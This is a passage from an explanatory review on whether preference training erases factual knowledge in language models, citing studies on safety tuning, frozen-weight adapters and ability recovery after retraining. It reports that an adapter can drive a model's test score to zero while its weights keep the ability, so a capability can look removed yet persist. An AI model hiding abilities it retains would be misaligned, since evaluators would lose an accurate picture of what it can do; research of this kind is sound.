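The evidence on style is much less informative about whether preference training removes factual knowledge, because none of these studies compares a model's recall of rare facts just before and just after that training. Some of them show that tuning can achieve its effects, or do considerable damage, without erasing anything.

Chen and colleagues eliminated unsafe answers on their tests without changing any of the layers where facts are stored, so safe behaviour of this kind evidently doesn't need space in them. But ordinary training does change those layers and could disturb the facts.

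The adapters that Ferrao and colleagues trained are an even clearer example, because Gemma's own weights stayed frozen. The larger model's GSM8K score still fell from 75.73 percent to zero, and removing the adapter would restore it. A model can therefore lose an ability completely on a test while its weights still contain everything that produced the earlier score.

Retraining gives more direct evidence that tuned models retain abilities they no longer use. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers fine-tuned language models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then retrained them to write such stories. The models needed fewer examples than a control model whose pre-training had included no twists, and they reached a lower loss. Some of the old ability must have survived the attempt to delete it. But a plot twist is a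 general pattern that many stories share, so the result may not extend to single facts such as a founding date.

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares LLaMA 2 13B with several fine-tuned versions, including one trained with DPO. For each ability, such as handling a particular language, it identifies the 1 percent of activation channels most closely tied to that ability. These channels overlapped across the versions, which suggests that fine-tuning preserves this broad structure, though not necessarily rare facts.
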